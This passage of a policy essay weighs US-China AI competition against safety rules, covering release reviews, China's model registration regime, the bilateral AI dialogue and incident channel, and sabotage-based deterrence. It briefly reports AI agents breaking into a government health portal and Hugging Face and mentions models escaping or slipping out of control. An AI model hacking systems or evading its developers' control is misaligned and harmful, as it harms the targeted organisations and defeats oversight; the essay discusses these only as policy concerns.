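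A 30-day review before each release need not slow a company's development work, because developers normally start on the next model before releasing the last one. If they kept working during reviews, each release would come 30 days late, but the delays would not add up. Customers would always be a month behind, which does hurt sales, and Chinese companies that copy the answers of released models would have to wait the extra month too. If a company instead stopped all work during a review, it would lose a quarter of a four-month lead, and with four releases a year it would lose four months annually.

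OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, after a good deal of safety testing, when it was still the best model available. OpenAI had fewer close competitors then, so the same wait might not be harmless now, but GPT-4's seven-month wait was far longer than any review Washington is considering.

Limits on development could slow companies more than publishing a safety plan would. The longest wait Dario Amodei has proposed between rounds of development is 90 days. If each round also took 90 days, that wait could halve a company's pace and put it six months behind after a year, which is more than the four-month gap Epoch estimates between the US and China. The company could probably make up some of that time with work that didn't use the new model. Even so, competition with China is a strong argument against a long wait that binds only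 American companies, but a weak one against requiring companies to publish a safety plan.

### China's own rules

China already regulates AI more tightly than the United States in one respect. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under the accompanying technical standard, developers test a model on at least 2,000 questions and show that it refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden ones. No American federal requirement is as close to a license. In July 2026, China added rules for chatbots that imitate people.

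Much of this is censorship, though. The assessments focus on what a model says, including about politics, and apply to services offered to the public. A Chinese company can train a very large model and use it internally without such approval. So China does have AI rules, but they do little to slow the work that worries people who say it has none.

Beijing may want to go further out of self-interest. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written after the leaders' May summit, one contributor thought China feared that American companies would develop powerful hacking models and deny it access, leaving its networks exposed. That fear would be a reason to support rules on misuse. But China also hopes AI agents will let it leap ahead, so the contributor expected it to pursue both guardrails and faster deployment.

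### The dialogue with Beijing

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, though the next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

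Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government health data portal and Hugging Face. Triolo pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing those reports. The United States has no federal reporting requirement of this kind. Here, a domestic safety rule would make cooperation with China easier, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an escape it doesn't know about.

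Before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he instead announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip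 row* found no major breakthrough.

The leaders' meeting was separate from the officials' dialogue. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that it took place or what it produced. Two Chinese commentaries suggest what it might have covered. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* called for the countries to agree first on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents to report and how quickly. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposed discussing what developers must do before releasing a system.

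None of this shows whether China would agree to slow down, because there is no public sign that Trump has asked. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). After Shenzhen, he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). The third premise may well be true, but its supporters are guessing how China would respond to a request to slow down.

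### Whether fear could produce restraint

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, gave a different reason to expect restraint. In "Superintelligence Strategy" they argued that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to build AI that could dominate it, first by spying and covert hacking, then perhaps by openly attacking the data centers or the power plants that supply them. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They reasoned that because each country would expect sabotage from the other, neither could gain by racing for dominance, and both might accept limits and inspections instead. The three therefore advised against a secret American crash program.

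Unlike nuclear retaliation, which would follow an attack, sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur needs to know when to act. Satellites can find a large data center but cannot detect improvements in the software inside. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in 2025 that deterrence through sabotage needs much clearer limits on what each country may build and better ways for the other to detect violations. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons and warned that the strategy could be destabilizing. Sabotage might also achieve little. A developer that keeps copies of its weights in several places would lose time and chips if one data center were destroyed, but it would still have the model.

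Governments can also be mistaken about what they see. CNN reported in September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft took off before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless, according to Huxiu's account of CNN's story. A country looking for signs of a secret AI project could make a similar mistake about a data center.

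Fear of AI itself may be a better basis for agreement than fear of sabotage. Suppose a hypothetical government values winning the race at 10, mutual restraint at 6 and a loss of control at −10. If it thinks winning carries a 10% chance of losing control, the expected value of winning is 8, so it would still prefer to win. At 30%, the value falls to 4 and restraint looks better, provided the government can check that its rival is also holding back. Agreement therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about the danger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

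### What losing the lead would mean

Bessent's argument for the fourth premise is about defense. He told CNBC that Chinese models are dangerous and that American laboratories provide the best protection against them, so "We must stay ahead." The head start that Mythos gave American banks supports his argument. But he was wrong to claim that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

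How much a lead matters depends on how quickly AI spreads and improves. If AI spreads slowly through the economy, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect, being four months behind for a while is a commercial disadvantage that a country can recover from. If AI soon starts to improve itself rapidly, a four-month lead could become decisive, but the same rapid improvement would give the leading company much less time to notice that it was losing control of its model. People who press the race argument often leave out this added risk.

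Someone can accept that losing the lead to China would be terrible and still support a particular rule. If losing it is half as bad as a catastrophe, a rule that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of losing the lead by less than two points. Audits and incident reports would probably pass that test even if they prevent very little, because they hardly slow anyone down. A year-long pause by the United States alone would have to prevent much more to pass.
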